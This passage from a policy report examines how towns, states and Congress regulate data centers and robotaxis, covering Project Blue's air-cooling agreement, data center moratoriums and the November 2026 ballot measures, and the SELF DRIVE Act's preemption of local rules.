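Beale kept the site but stopped depending on the city. In December 2025 the state's Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, voted 4–1 to approve a power agreement for the project (Axios, *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*, 2025). Later that month the county's supervisors voted 3–2 to approve a binding agreement with Beale (Tucson Spotlight, *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote*). Under that agreement, the data centers will use air cooling.

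Tucson's refusal probably saved a lot of water, since Beale had to redesign the cooling without the city's supply. Air cooling generally uses more electricity, so the change moved part of the burden from the city's water system to the regional grid. The city also gave up its share of the revenue and its chance to negotiate conditions. That may have been a good trade for residents who cared mainly about water in a desert, but those who wanted no data center at all still got one on the city's edge.

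Google also changed its cooling plans in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. In 2020, Chile's national environmental authorities had approved a data center there that would have drawn on groundwater. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit because the assessment had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google said that September that it would restart the application with air cooling. The Chilean judges looked at whether the approval had dealt adequately with water, which gave the developer a reason to change the project. The Virginia judges asked only whether the county had followed its rules on notice, and a ruling on that question can leave the design unchanged.

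### What conditions cover, and who can enforce them

In Virginia, a developer offers conditions, called proffers, with its rezoning application, and they become binding when the board adopts them. Elsewhere a council or agency may write conditions itself, or put similar terms in a contract. The three American cases produced terms on several subjects:

| Subject | Term | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
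| Noise | Digital Gateway: 60 decibels by day and 55 at night at the edge of residential land | Did not cover construction, or generators during power cuts |
| Building height | Digital Gateway: caps of 60 to 85 feet across most of the site | Neighbors still expected to lose their views |
| Water | Project Blue: air cooling, with water only for general uses such as fire suppression | More electricity |
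| Generators | xAI in Memphis: 15 turbines | No continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides |
| Payments | Project Blue: $15 million in community investments | About 0.4% of the $3.6 billion first phase |

The exemptions can matter as much as the limits. One neighbor of the Digital Gateway expected 10 to 15 years of construction, and the noise cap would have given him little protection from it. A setback, a minimum distance between a building and the edge of the site, would have helped people like Cameron Rohrer, whose property is 130 feet from the Compass land. But a setback has to be large to reduce a constant low hum, and a developer will resist giving up that much land.

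A community benefits agreement is a contract between a developer and residents' groups. The groups usually promise to support the project, or at least not to fight it, in return for things such as local hiring, parks or money for schools. Because both sides agree voluntarily, the contract can cover subjects that a council could not lawfully impose as a condition. The groups that sign can also enforce it in court. The government normally has to enforce a permit condition, but the condition protects everyone nearby and usually still applies if the land changes owners. A contract protects only the people its terms cover, and the groups that sign may not speak for the whole neighborhood.

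Pima County, not a residents' group, signed the deal with Beale that AZBEX calls a community benefit agreement, so residents will probably have to persuade the county to act if Beale breaks its promises. The county also negotiated late, six months after it rezoned the land and agreed to sell it. Refusing to do so could have stopped the project on that site. AZ Luminaria (2025) described officials rushing to add oversight as construction approached. Memphis instead passed an ordinance, which a later council could repeal, that sets aside 25% of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to the company's sites.

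### The evidence on taxes, jobs, electricity bills and water

Tax revenue is the strongest local argument for data centers. Ann Wheeler, who chaired Prince William's board when it approved the Digital Gateway, said the county's projected revenue from data centers rose from about $65 million in fiscal 2020 to about $550 million in fiscal 2027. Wheeler had an interest in defending the policy, but the increase is large enough to pay for schools or cut taxes on homes. Such revenue may matter even more to poorer places. The head of Georgia's chamber of commerce told NPR that one rural community was recruiting a data center after it lost its largest employer and 70% of its tax base.

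States often pay for part of this gain. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers now costs the state about $1.9 billion a year. A county that approves a project collects the property tax, while taxpayers across Virginia share the cost of the exemption. A project can therefore look better to a county board than it would to the state. Critics of local control usually raise the opposite problem, that towns refuse projects because most of the benefits go elsewhere.

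Data centers create many jobs during construction but relatively few afterward. Scott cites an industry estimate that data centers supported about 78,000 jobs in Virginia in 2023, including 17,900 in running the buildings and 36,700 in construction. Most of the rest were in other businesses supported by the industry's spending. Studies that Scott reviewed found 12 to 30 temporary construction jobs for each permanent one, and Beale's own forecast for Project Blue is about 17 to one. Construction work can last for years in a region that keeps building, as Northern Virginia has, but a town with a single project can't count on that.

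The effect on electricity bills is harder to measure. Residential bills rose 6% nationally in the year to October 2025, and Scott reports increases of 13% in Virginia and 15% in Illinois, both of which have many data centers. But prices rose only 3.8% in Texas, which has more data centers than any state except Virginia. Fuel costs, inflation and grid repairs also raise bills, so comparing states can't show how much data centers add. Virginia's legislative auditors provide a more useful estimate because they looked at one state's future demand. They projected that data centers could add $33 a month to a home's bill by 2040.

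Refusing a data center doesn't by itself protect a town from that increase, because utilities spread many of their costs across all their customers. Residents may pay for power lines that serve a building two counties away. State utility commissions can make data centers pay for the equipment they need, and Oregon and Virginia passed laws in 2025 that take steps toward requiring this.

Water use varies so much with the cooling system that a national average is a poor estimate for a particular project. Scott gives 300,000 gallons a day for an average company data center and up to 5 million for the largest. In Newton County, Georgia, a Meta data center uses 10% of the county's water, and water rates there are due to rise by 33% over two years. One family living 1,000 feet away had failing taps and sediment in their well, which they suspected construction had caused. Wheeler, by contrast, said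 the Digital Gateway's air-cooled buildings would not have needed much water. Local officials can settle much of this disagreement before they vote by asking for the planned cooling system and its peak daily water use, then writing both into the conditions.

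## 2026: moratoriums and ballot votes on data centers

In 2026, many local governments paused all data center applications while they wrote rules, and in dozens of places voters decided the matter themselves. Opposition to individual projects also grew. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. It also counted 833 groups opposing data centers, up from 396 at the end of 2025.

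### What the counts include

Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Its analysts search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. The company sells the detailed reports, so outsiders must pay to check the 2026 totals project by project. Because it sells research on political risk, it also has little to gain from finding that the risk is small. But Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, described individual projects and explained the method.

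A project counts as blocked if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It counts as delayed if reviews, lawsuits or protests have disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Only $18 billion of the $64 billion in the first report was blocked. More than half of the other $46 billion came from one project, the Digital Gateway in Virginia's Prince William County, which was still in court at the time.

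The delayed category is broad. Officials in Powhatan County, Virginia, had already approved a $3 billion project by 3–2, but the report counted it as delayed, partly because the new power lines it needed might set off another dispute. The report also warned that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since a project can stall for lack of electricity or customers.

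The dollar values are mostly what developers announced, not what they had spent. A few very large proposals can dominate a total, as the Digital Gateway did, so the number of projects is a more reliable measure of the trend.

That number fell in the second quarter of 2026, when Data Center Watch counted 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion. The number of opposition groups barely changed, at 843. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the halted investment at an estimated $64 billion. Relae's 16 can't be compared with Data Center Watch's 45, which includes delays. Both counts suggest that opposition stopped or slowed more projects than in 2025, but not that it grew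 every quarter.

### How a moratorium works and when it ends

Under its moratorium, Edmond, Oklahoma, can't accept rezoning or building-permit applications for building, expanding or operating a data center, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. If officials haven't finished writing permanent rules when a moratorium expires, they must either extend it or start accepting applications under the old rules. Edmond's council voted 5–0 on 9 November to extend its moratorium until 30 June 2027.

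In Memphis, where residents had fought xAI's gas turbines, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 council vote. On 20 October the council passed a 135-day pause by 7–5. If the pause began that day, it will end in early March 2027. It applies to new projects, so it does not affect the data center xAI has already built. The draft ordinance named at least a dozen subjects for the city to consider, including backup generators, wastewater, vibration and air quality. The council discussed data center legislation on 9 November but did not vote on any rules.

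Marshalltown, Iowa, had even less time, because the four-month moratorium it adopted in August 2026 was due to end in December. On 9 November, the council debated the proposed zoning rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to its planning commission. One council member had wanted a longer moratorium from the start. A short moratorium puts useful pressure on officials to finish the rules, but a developer may only have to wait a few months.

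Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" before anyone had applied to build one. Mayor Lauren McLean proposed it three days after the November election, and the council approved it four days later, effective immediately. In some states, a developer who has already filed an application can insist on the rules in force when it was filed. A city with no applications avoids that dispute and doesn't have to give up jobs or tax revenue promised by a particular project. But its officials have no plans to study and must guess what kind of data center they are writing rules for.

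Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several other places that acted before receiving a proposal:

| Place | Length of moratorium | Reason for acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superior, Wisconsin | One year, from June 2026 | Google had proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months, from June 2026 | Time to write land-use and environmental rules |
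| Harpersville, Alabama | Six months, from August 2026 | Developers had approached nearby communities |
| Independence County, Arkansas | August 2026 through 2031 | Limited local water supply |

Superior's moratorium can keep the city from becoming the next site, but it can't stop the project that prompted it, because Hermantown is in another state. Independence County's five-year moratorium is closer to a ban than a pause, since few councils need that long to write a zoning code. A county that believes it lacks the water for a data center could pass a permanent rule on that basis, which residents and landowners could then challenge or defend on its merits.

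A moratorium allows meaningful oversight because it comes before deployment and carries a real power to refuse. Whether it leads to better-informed decisions depends on what officials do while it lasts. A council that uses the time to learn how data centers cool their equipment can set useful limits on water use and noise. If it just waits for public anger to fade, it will know little more when the next application arrives.

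### Port Washington votes on subsidies, Monterey Park on land

In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved an initiative requiring the city to get their consent before it creates a tax incremental district with a base value of at least $10 million or project costs above $10 million. In such a district, growth in property tax revenue pays for roads, pipes and other costs of new development. The vote was 2,710 to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

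The initiative did not affect the data center campus that the city had already approved. It covers any large development that needs such a district, so a data center that doesn't need one can avoid a vote. Still, residents can now veto a subsidy that they could previously only comment on.

In Monterey Park, California, 86% of voters supported Measure NDC, which the city put on the ballot. It amended the city's land use plan to prohibit data centers. This restriction is broader than Port Washington's because it applies however a developer pays for the project. But officials can't approve even a small or unusually quiet data center without changing the plan again.

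Voters have also blocked projects by replacing officials. In June 2023, residents of Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center. The new board canceled the project a month later. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every town council member who supported a data center Amazon had proposed. Elections can therefore work even where state law doesn't allow a vote on the project itself, but residents may have to wait years for the next election, and the council members they choose will also decide every other issue before the council.

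### The November 2026 votes

On 3 November 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They had also done so in all six local votes earlier in the year, for a total of 46 out of 47. In 27 of the November contests, voters approved a limit or a statement of opposition. In the other 13, they defeated a measure that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The results break down as follows:

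| What voters did | Measures | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Banned only large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Adopted six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
| Required voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Introduced zoning in unincorporated areas | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
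| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Rejected rezonings or other steps toward a project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Opposed data centers in non-binding votes | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |

Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Its voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

Voters stopped fewer projects than the score of 40 out of 41 suggests. Nine of the votes had no legal force. Four others concerned parcels in Wilmington, Ohio, that the city had rezoned for a single $6 billion data center. Ohio had 21 of the measures, so the results are more representative of that state than of the country.

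Still, the results were consistent across different kinds of questions. Voters approved measures to restrict data centers and rejected measures to allow or endorse one, so a general tendency to vote yes or no doesn't explain this pattern.

Grove City's measure may be the most useful model for a town that doesn't want to refuse every project in advance. Its voters must now approve any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or need more than half a million gallons of water a day. The measure also sets enforceable standards for a project's effects on the community. Small projects can go ahead without the cost of an election, and residents can veto large ones, the kind of power Arnstein placed near the top of her ladder.

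A weakness of voting on each project is that voters can only say yes or no. They can't ask the developer for a quieter cooling system and then vote again the following week, as a council can. The risk of losing may persuade a developer to offer better terms before the vote, but someone still has to negotiate them. Grove City's standards partly solve this by setting some terms before any developer proposes a project.

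Three more votes were due in December: two on bonds for data centers in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one on a ban in Mandan, North Dakota.

### How a vote can fail to reach the ballot

According to Data Center Watch, 17 proposed measures on data centers had advanced by late September 2026, and ten had failed to. Opponents first have to collect enough valid signatures. Opponents in Wilmington needed 1,122 and filed 1,529. Opponents of a rezoning in Frederick County, Maryland, needed 15,611. In Joplin, Missouri, a group that wanted referendums on an annexation and rezoning needed about 5,000 but collected about 2,800.

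A petition with many signatures can fail on a technicality. In Marana, Arizona, a group called Arizonans for Responsible Development submitted about 2,800 signatures for a referendum on the rezoning of a 600-acre data center campus. The town clerk ruled the signatures invalid because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties, according to Ballotpedia. The group then asked to withdraw the petitions, and the clerk refused.

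Another residents' group then sued to have the signatures accepted, while a company connected to Beale Infrastructure, the developer of Project Blue near Tucson, sued to have the petitions withdrawn. A rule about legal descriptions is meant to ensure that people know exactly which land they are voting on, but it also gives a clerk grounds to reject thousands of signatures for a mistake unrelated to whether residents support the vote.

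In Independence, Missouri, opponents wanted voters to decide on a tax incentive ordinance for a data center, but the city said its charter did not allow a referendum on that subject. They sued, and on 25 March 2026 Judge Jennifer Phillips ruled for the city. Residents would have to change the charter or elect a council that opposes the incentives, because collecting more signatures would not solve the problem. Port Washington's voters applied their new rule to future projects, which may be safer for a town that fears a similar ruling.

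In Mason, Michigan, the council passed an ordinance to regulate data centers, and residents who thought it too weak submitted 700 signatures to overturn it. On 16 March, the council voted 4–2 to repeal the ordinance instead of holding a referendum. Mayor Russell Whipple said the council could reenact it at the next meeting or pass a different one, whereas waiting for a vote would have suspended the ordinance for five months.

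The mayor had a point, because a town without rules for five months would have been poorly placed to handle a developer's application. But the repeal also took away the residents' vote without guaranteeing a stricter ordinance. A referendum can overturn a council's decision without controlling what replaces it. An initiative would have let Mason's residents write the stricter rules themselves, if the law allowed one on the subject.

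### Do the people at hearings speak for the town?

Developers sometimes dismiss opponents at hearings as a vocal minority, and research on housing gives this claim some support. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied thousands of comments about housing at planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts and matched the speakers to voter records. Older people, men, homeowners and longtime residents were more likely to speak. Speakers also opposed new housing much more than the general public did.

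The likely reasons apply to data centers too. Evening meetings are easier to attend for people who don't have small children or work nights, and a neighbor who expects noise has more reason to go than a resident who might pay slightly lower taxes. So Chandler's 200 comments against a data center could not, on their own, show what a city of that size thought.

Ballots correct much of this bias because people can vote without spending hours at a meeting or speaking in public. The November measures also shared a ballot with the congressional elections, so they reached many people who would never follow a zoning case. Only Harwood's vote went against the speakers at hearings. If those speakers had been badly out of step with the public, as speakers on housing were, many of the measures should have done so.

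However, the places that voted were not typical. In many of them, opponents had organized well enough to get a petition onto the ballot, while towns that welcomed a data center had little reason to hold a vote. People who vote in local elections also tend to be older and more settled than nonvoters. The results are good evidence of majority opinion among voters in those towns, but much weaker evidence about towns that never voted.

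Polls can fill part of that gap. In October 2026, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The poll covered the whole state, including towns without a measure, but a temporary ban is easier to support than a permanent one. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that 59% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community.

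The opposition also comes from both parties. Data Center Watch's first report found that, among elected officials who had publicly opposed large data centers proposed in their districts, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Republicans more often criticized tax breaks and strain on the power grid, while Democrats more often criticized the environmental effects.

The influence of data centers on votes for candidates is harder to judge. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to DCD's *NBC exit poll*, but many of them would presumably have chosen the same party anyway. In September, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently determined who won.

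Online petitions are weaker evidence of local opinion than ballots or polls. A Change.org petition against a proposed project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026, but people who live far from Tennessee could sign it.

Even a representative local vote leaves out people elsewhere who would benefit from a project. A survey cited in Data Center Watch's first report found that most Americans supported building data centers in general, but most were skeptical of having one in their own community. That pattern supports the argument against local vetoes. The 71% result in the Ohio survey suggests that some of the general support had faded by late 2026, although the two surveys asked different questions.

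### Do rejected projects die or move?

After Tucson refused Project Blue, its developers continued the project by keeping it outside the city and changing how it would be cooled. Data Center Watch's first report describes six blocked projects, and by early 2025 the developers of two of them had announced similar or revised plans.

The larger of these was in Arizona, where the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye in May 2024 after residents pressed local authorities to refuse the rezoning. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, near the airport, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the withdrawn project still made up more than three-quarters of the $18 billion that its report counted as blocked.

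In Henrico County, Virginia, the developer DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal for a data center of up to 195,000 square feet after residents and county staff raised concerns about noise and appearance. In February 2025, it announced a single-story, 65,000-square-foot building on the same site, farther from homes and behind a self-storage facility. Neighbors had won a much smaller building, but this part of the property didn't need rezoning, so they lost the chance to have elected officials vote it down. The county still had to approve the site plan.

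The report mentions no replacement for the other four projects, including one in Peculiar, Missouri, where the city removed data centers from its zoning ordinance. Those projects may still have moved, since a developer can go to another state under a different company name and people tracking the original site might not notice. Six projects are too few to estimate how often projects relocate, especially since all six decisions came before most of the 2026 moratoriums and bans. Moving to the next county may now be harder because that county may have a moratorium too.

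National construction figures suggest that many companies are still finding sites. Data center construction reached a record in the first half of 2026, and Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest market, according to Vincent (2026), which covers a report by the property firm CBRE. The need for local approval had begun to limit where companies could build, as access to electricity and fiber already did. The shift to Atlanta is consistent with opposition in Virginia pushing projects elsewhere, but a shortage of electricity could also explain it.

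Only 1.4% of data center space in the main markets was vacant, so a developer that loses one site has a strong reason to look for another. The shortage also makes delays costly even when they don't kill a project, which gives towns more leverage over the terms. Residents can often keep a data center out of their own town, but there is much less evidence that this reduces the number built overall, since a rejected project may move to a place with fewer organized neighbors and weaker rules.

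## 2025 and 2026: states and Congress consider overruling local rules

A state or Congress can overrule a city's rules on robotaxis or data centers. Texas has already barred its cities from regulating driverless cars, and a bill in Congress would limit the rules that states and cities can set for them.

### What the SELF DRIVE Act would override

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require the manufacturer of a driverless car to write a safety case, as California's DMV now requires. The manufacturer would certify the safety case itself and give it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, on request. Nobody would have to approve it before the cars went into service.

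Once a manufacturer had a safety case, no state or local government could keep a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" selling its cars or introducing them into interstate commerce. States and cities also could not require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them.

How much power the bill would take from cities depends on what counts as introducing a car into commerce. In *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley expected the January draft to "slice that patchwork to tatters", referring to the varied state and local rules. But the firm thought states and cities might still be able to regulate cars already in use, for example by revoking an operating license. The wording suits a carmaker that sells cars to the public but is harder to apply to Waymo, which runs its own fleet. Courts would have to decide whether sending cars to a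 new city counts as introducing them into commerce.

The bill also lists subjects on which states and cities would keep whatever authority they have. They include traffic laws, vehicle registration, insurance, environmental rules and "congestion management". Applied to the rules that cities and states have tried or proposed, the text would probably work like this:

| Rule | Likely effect of the bill |
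| --- | --- |
| A city ban on all driverless cars | Barred if the manufacturer has a safety case |
| A human monitor in every car, as Minneapolis's council wanted | Open to dispute |
| A cap on the number of robotaxis downtown | Might survive as congestion management |
| Police notices for traffic violations | Survive as traffic law |
| The California DMV's ban on Waymo using freeways | Might survive as a rule on cars already in use |
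| A duty to report serious crashes to the state | Barred |
| A duty to report cars stuck in traffic | Outside the clause on crash reports |

The bill's protection for congestion management only preserves authority that a city already has, and California's cities have no power to cap robotaxi fleets. San Francisco therefore couldn't use the clause to impose the staged expansion it proposed in 2023, even if it described the plan as congestion management. In California, the bill puts the DMV's powers at more risk than San Francisco's. If a court held that the bill overrode the DMV's permit, a safety case that the company certified itself would replace one that the DMV had evaluated.

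### Crash data and stalled cars

The bill would replace state crash reports with a national database. Manufacturers would report crashes that involved, for example, a death, a trip to the hospital or a collision with a pedestrian. State and local transportation agencies could see the reports but could not disclose confidential business information in them. The public would get a version without that information.

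The database would do little for San Francisco, because it would leave out incidents in which a car blocks a fire engine without crashing. Manufacturers would also report their mileage every quarter, but the text requires only totals, not figures for each city.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised this gap at a hearing in January. She wanted more data "on unexpected stoppages and how they affect first responders", according to Smart Cities Dive (2026), and cited the previous month's San Francisco blackout.

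One provision resembles what San Francisco had asked for. The US transportation secretary could let companies carry paying passengers while they test cars that do not meet ordinary federal vehicle standards, and could limit the number of those cars "on a jurisdiction-by-jurisdiction basis". The secretary could therefore cap a test fleet in one city, but the city would have no part in the decision.

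### A one-vote majority

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, wrote the draft. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship before a House subcommittee voted on 10 February, and she voted no. The bill advanced 12–11, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reported that opponents objected to the preemption clause and that some considered the data requirements weak. Dingell still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law eventually, although versions of the bill had failed several times since 2017.

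In mid-June, the full Energy and Commerce Committee still had no bipartisan agreement on the bill, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, by the lawyers Peters, Fischer and Little (2026). The framework in their headline belongs to a different bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which would spend $580 billion on roads, transit and other transportation over five years. Despite the headline, only the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee had passed that bill, by 62–2 on 22 May.

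The BUILD America 250 Act covers driverless trucks, buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, but not most robotaxis. Its preemption is also much narrower. Under an existing law that the bill would extend to driverless trucks, federal officials can override a state safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if they find any of the following:

- The rule has no safety benefit.
- It is incompatible with the federal rule.
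- It places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce.

A trucking company can't use this law to challenge a state rule in court. It has to persuade the federal trucking regulator to act, and the regulator has rarely done so. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* concluded that states and cities would keep "considerable leeway" over driverless vehicles. But the regulator could override a rule that made streets safer if it thought the rule burdened commerce too much.

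The highway bill matters for robotaxis mainly because Energy and Commerce leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the final package. A member of Congress who would vote against the preemption clause on its own might accept it in a bill that pays for roads and bridges in their home state.

### What a Texas city has left

Texas cities can do little about autonomous vehicles because state law completely overrides local rules. The City of Austin tells residents on its *Autonomous Vehicles* page that "cities in Texas cannot regulate autonomous vehicles". The page cites a 2017 law that bans any "franchise or other regulation" by cities. The legislature reworded the law in 2025 but kept that ban. A franchise is permission to run a service on public streets, often in return for fees or conditions. A Texas city therefore cannot charge a robotaxi company for that permission or attach conditions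 to it.

Austin has tried to use its remaining influence. An adviser in the city's mobility office told the Austin Monitor, "We can't regulate, but we do have an expectations document." The document covers sharing information and training city staff to deal with the cars. The city also publishes residents' reports of incidents. It had 127 reports from 2023 onward at the time of the Monitor's article. A company can ignore Austin's expectations without breaking any law, although the reports may embarrass it or give state officials a reason to act.

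The 2017 law also barred state agencies from adding their own regulations. The legislature did not order a statewide permit system until 2025, so for eight years Texas cities could not regulate the cars and no state agency issued permits for them.

The state permit is not especially demanding. Among other things, a company must certify that its cars are insured and that it has given the state police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with them. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* page explains that the authorization is free and does not expire. The public therefore has no regular occasion, such as a renewal hearing, to ask whether the cars have lived up to the plan, where Austin's log could be useful evidence.

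### Overriding data center zoning, in either direction

A state legislature that wanted more data centers could overrule local zoning, as Texas overruled local robotaxi rules. It could make data centers a permitted use everywhere, or give the decision to a state board. Such a law would weaken towns like Chandler the most, because refusing to rezone land is their strongest way to contest a data center.

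A state can also overrule towns that want data centers. A statewide moratorium would stop a rural county from recruiting one to replace a lost employer, even if every resident supported it. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium bill. In Ohio, a proposed 25-megawatt limit would take away part of the power Grove City's voters gave themselves in November, because they could still refuse a very large project but could no longer approve one.

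Unlike a local limit, a statewide limit still applies when a developer builds just outside a town, as Project Blue did near Tucson. Statewide limits also protect places where few residents have the time to organize. But one decision then has to fit both a town short of water and a town with an empty factory and spare power lines.

Congress would break with custom by overriding zoning for data centers, but it has limited local zoning before. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, cities still decide where cell towers may go, but their rules may not "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" wireless service. A city must also put a refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. A similar law for data centers would let towns keep holding hearings and setting conditions, but it would make outright bans like those of November 2026 very hard to defend.

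The federal government can also try to help a developer in ways that don't involve zoning, as the Justice Department did in the lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Mississippi.

### Laws on AI in general

A law overriding state rules on AI in general could reach further than one about cars. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

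If Congress extended such an override to cities, some facial recognition bans would be more exposed than others. The ban on private use in Portland, Oregon, would be an obvious target, while San Francisco's ban might be safer because it covers only the city's own departments. In a 1993 case about the cleanup of Boston Harbor, the US Supreme Court held that federal labor law did not stop a public agency from setting terms for its own construction project, as a private owner could. San Francisco could make a similar argument about what its police buy. Congress could still pass a law that explicitly covered purchasing. The city also has no such defense against its own state.

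By December, the main proposals in Congress had moved away from overriding state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an analysis by the news site Transformer, compared three bills on the most capable AI models, including a revised one from Trahan. All three would set a federal minimum and leave states free to demand more.

### One rule or many

Companies that want a national rule mainly argue that conflicting local rules make it harder to offer the same product everywhere. Some states, for example, allow only tests of driverless cars, and others require a person behind the wheel. The industry "could face serious obstacles" if every city wrote its own rules, according to The Texas Tribune's paraphrase of Collin Moffett, a regional transportation planner in Texas. A company that needs permits from 50 different offices may skip the smaller cities, leaving their residents without the service.

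A slow permit process also delays the safety benefit that Waymo's crash figures suggest. Much the same software drives the cars in every city, so it would be wasteful for each city to test whether the cars can recognize a pedestrian. A federal agency could test this once, with engineers few cities could afford to hire.

This argument would be stronger if the agency had a standard to apply. Latta presented his bill as a way to fill gaps in federal safety rules, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). Those gaps remained after the subcommittee vote. In July, the Trump administration was still developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026). In September, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy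 Unveils New National AV Strategy* (U.S. Department of Transportation) listed the "first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" among the goals.

The SELF DRIVE Act might not fill those gaps quickly either. The January draft gave NHTSA until September 2027 to issue its standard, but the preemption clause depends on whether a manufacturer has written a safety case, so the draft could override local rules before the standard exists. The safety case would have to show that a car responds "appropriately" to people on the street, and a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what that means. Testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) objected to the draft's "elimination of accountability to state and local governments" and to its omission of consumer and safety protections.

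A national test would also miss much of what local fire crews know about their own streets. When different places have different rules, everyone can see which ones work. Congressman Kevin Mullin's bill, for example, would apply much of California's approach to emergency crews nationwide. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city's mayor and its transit and public safety officials support the bill, so they evidently don't object to national rules that help their fire crews.

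The case for one national test is strongest for vehicle design, because how well a car detects a cyclist changes little from one city to the next. Local rules make more sense for fleet size, since the number of cars a district can absorb during a festival or a blackout depends on the place. Congress could take over regulation of vehicle design and leave fleet limits and emergency access to states and cities, but it should have a working design standard in place before it cancels state and local ones.

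### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and lead to hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

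The SELF DRIVE Act will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it by early January. Latta or an ally could reintroduce it, but it advanced by one vote under a Republican majority and will need new terms under a Democratic one. Those terms are more likely to soften the preemption clause than to remove it, because Dingell wants a national law but objected to this version. Trahan's request for data on stalled cars would be an obvious addition, and the data would directly benefit cities.

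The highway bill may change less than the election results suggest. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that Rick Larsen, the Washington Democrat likely to chair the House transportation committee, said he would not start from scratch because "we just don't have the time". Transportation for America, an advocacy group, wants Democrats to drop the BUILD America 250 Act. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, asked why the new committee should begin with legislation that many departing members had written.

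*What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Congress extended the current highway law only until 11 December 2026. If Congress passes another short extension, the new Congress will have to write the long-term bill, and supporters of national robotaxi rules will get another chance to attach them. Even if that attempt failed, Austin would be unable to regulate the cars, because the restrictions on the city come from the Texas legislature.

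## How far local decisions reach into advanced AI

Most AI systems that cities have fought over do one job, such as matching faces or driving a car. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, enters local politics mainly through the data centers used to train and run it. Towns can often refuse these data centers, but that power gives them almost no influence over the models.

### Use, operation and housing

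A community might want to control how people use an AI system, how the system operates physically, or where its computers are housed. Its power varies greatly between the three:

| What the community wants to control | Example | Who usually decides | What the decision can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Facial recognition for police | The city, as buyer and employer | Whether city staff use the system, and for what |
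| Physical operation | Robotaxis | The state, in California and Texas | Where the cars drive and how they respond to fire crews |
| Housing | Data centers | The city or county, through zoning | Land use, noise, water and generators |

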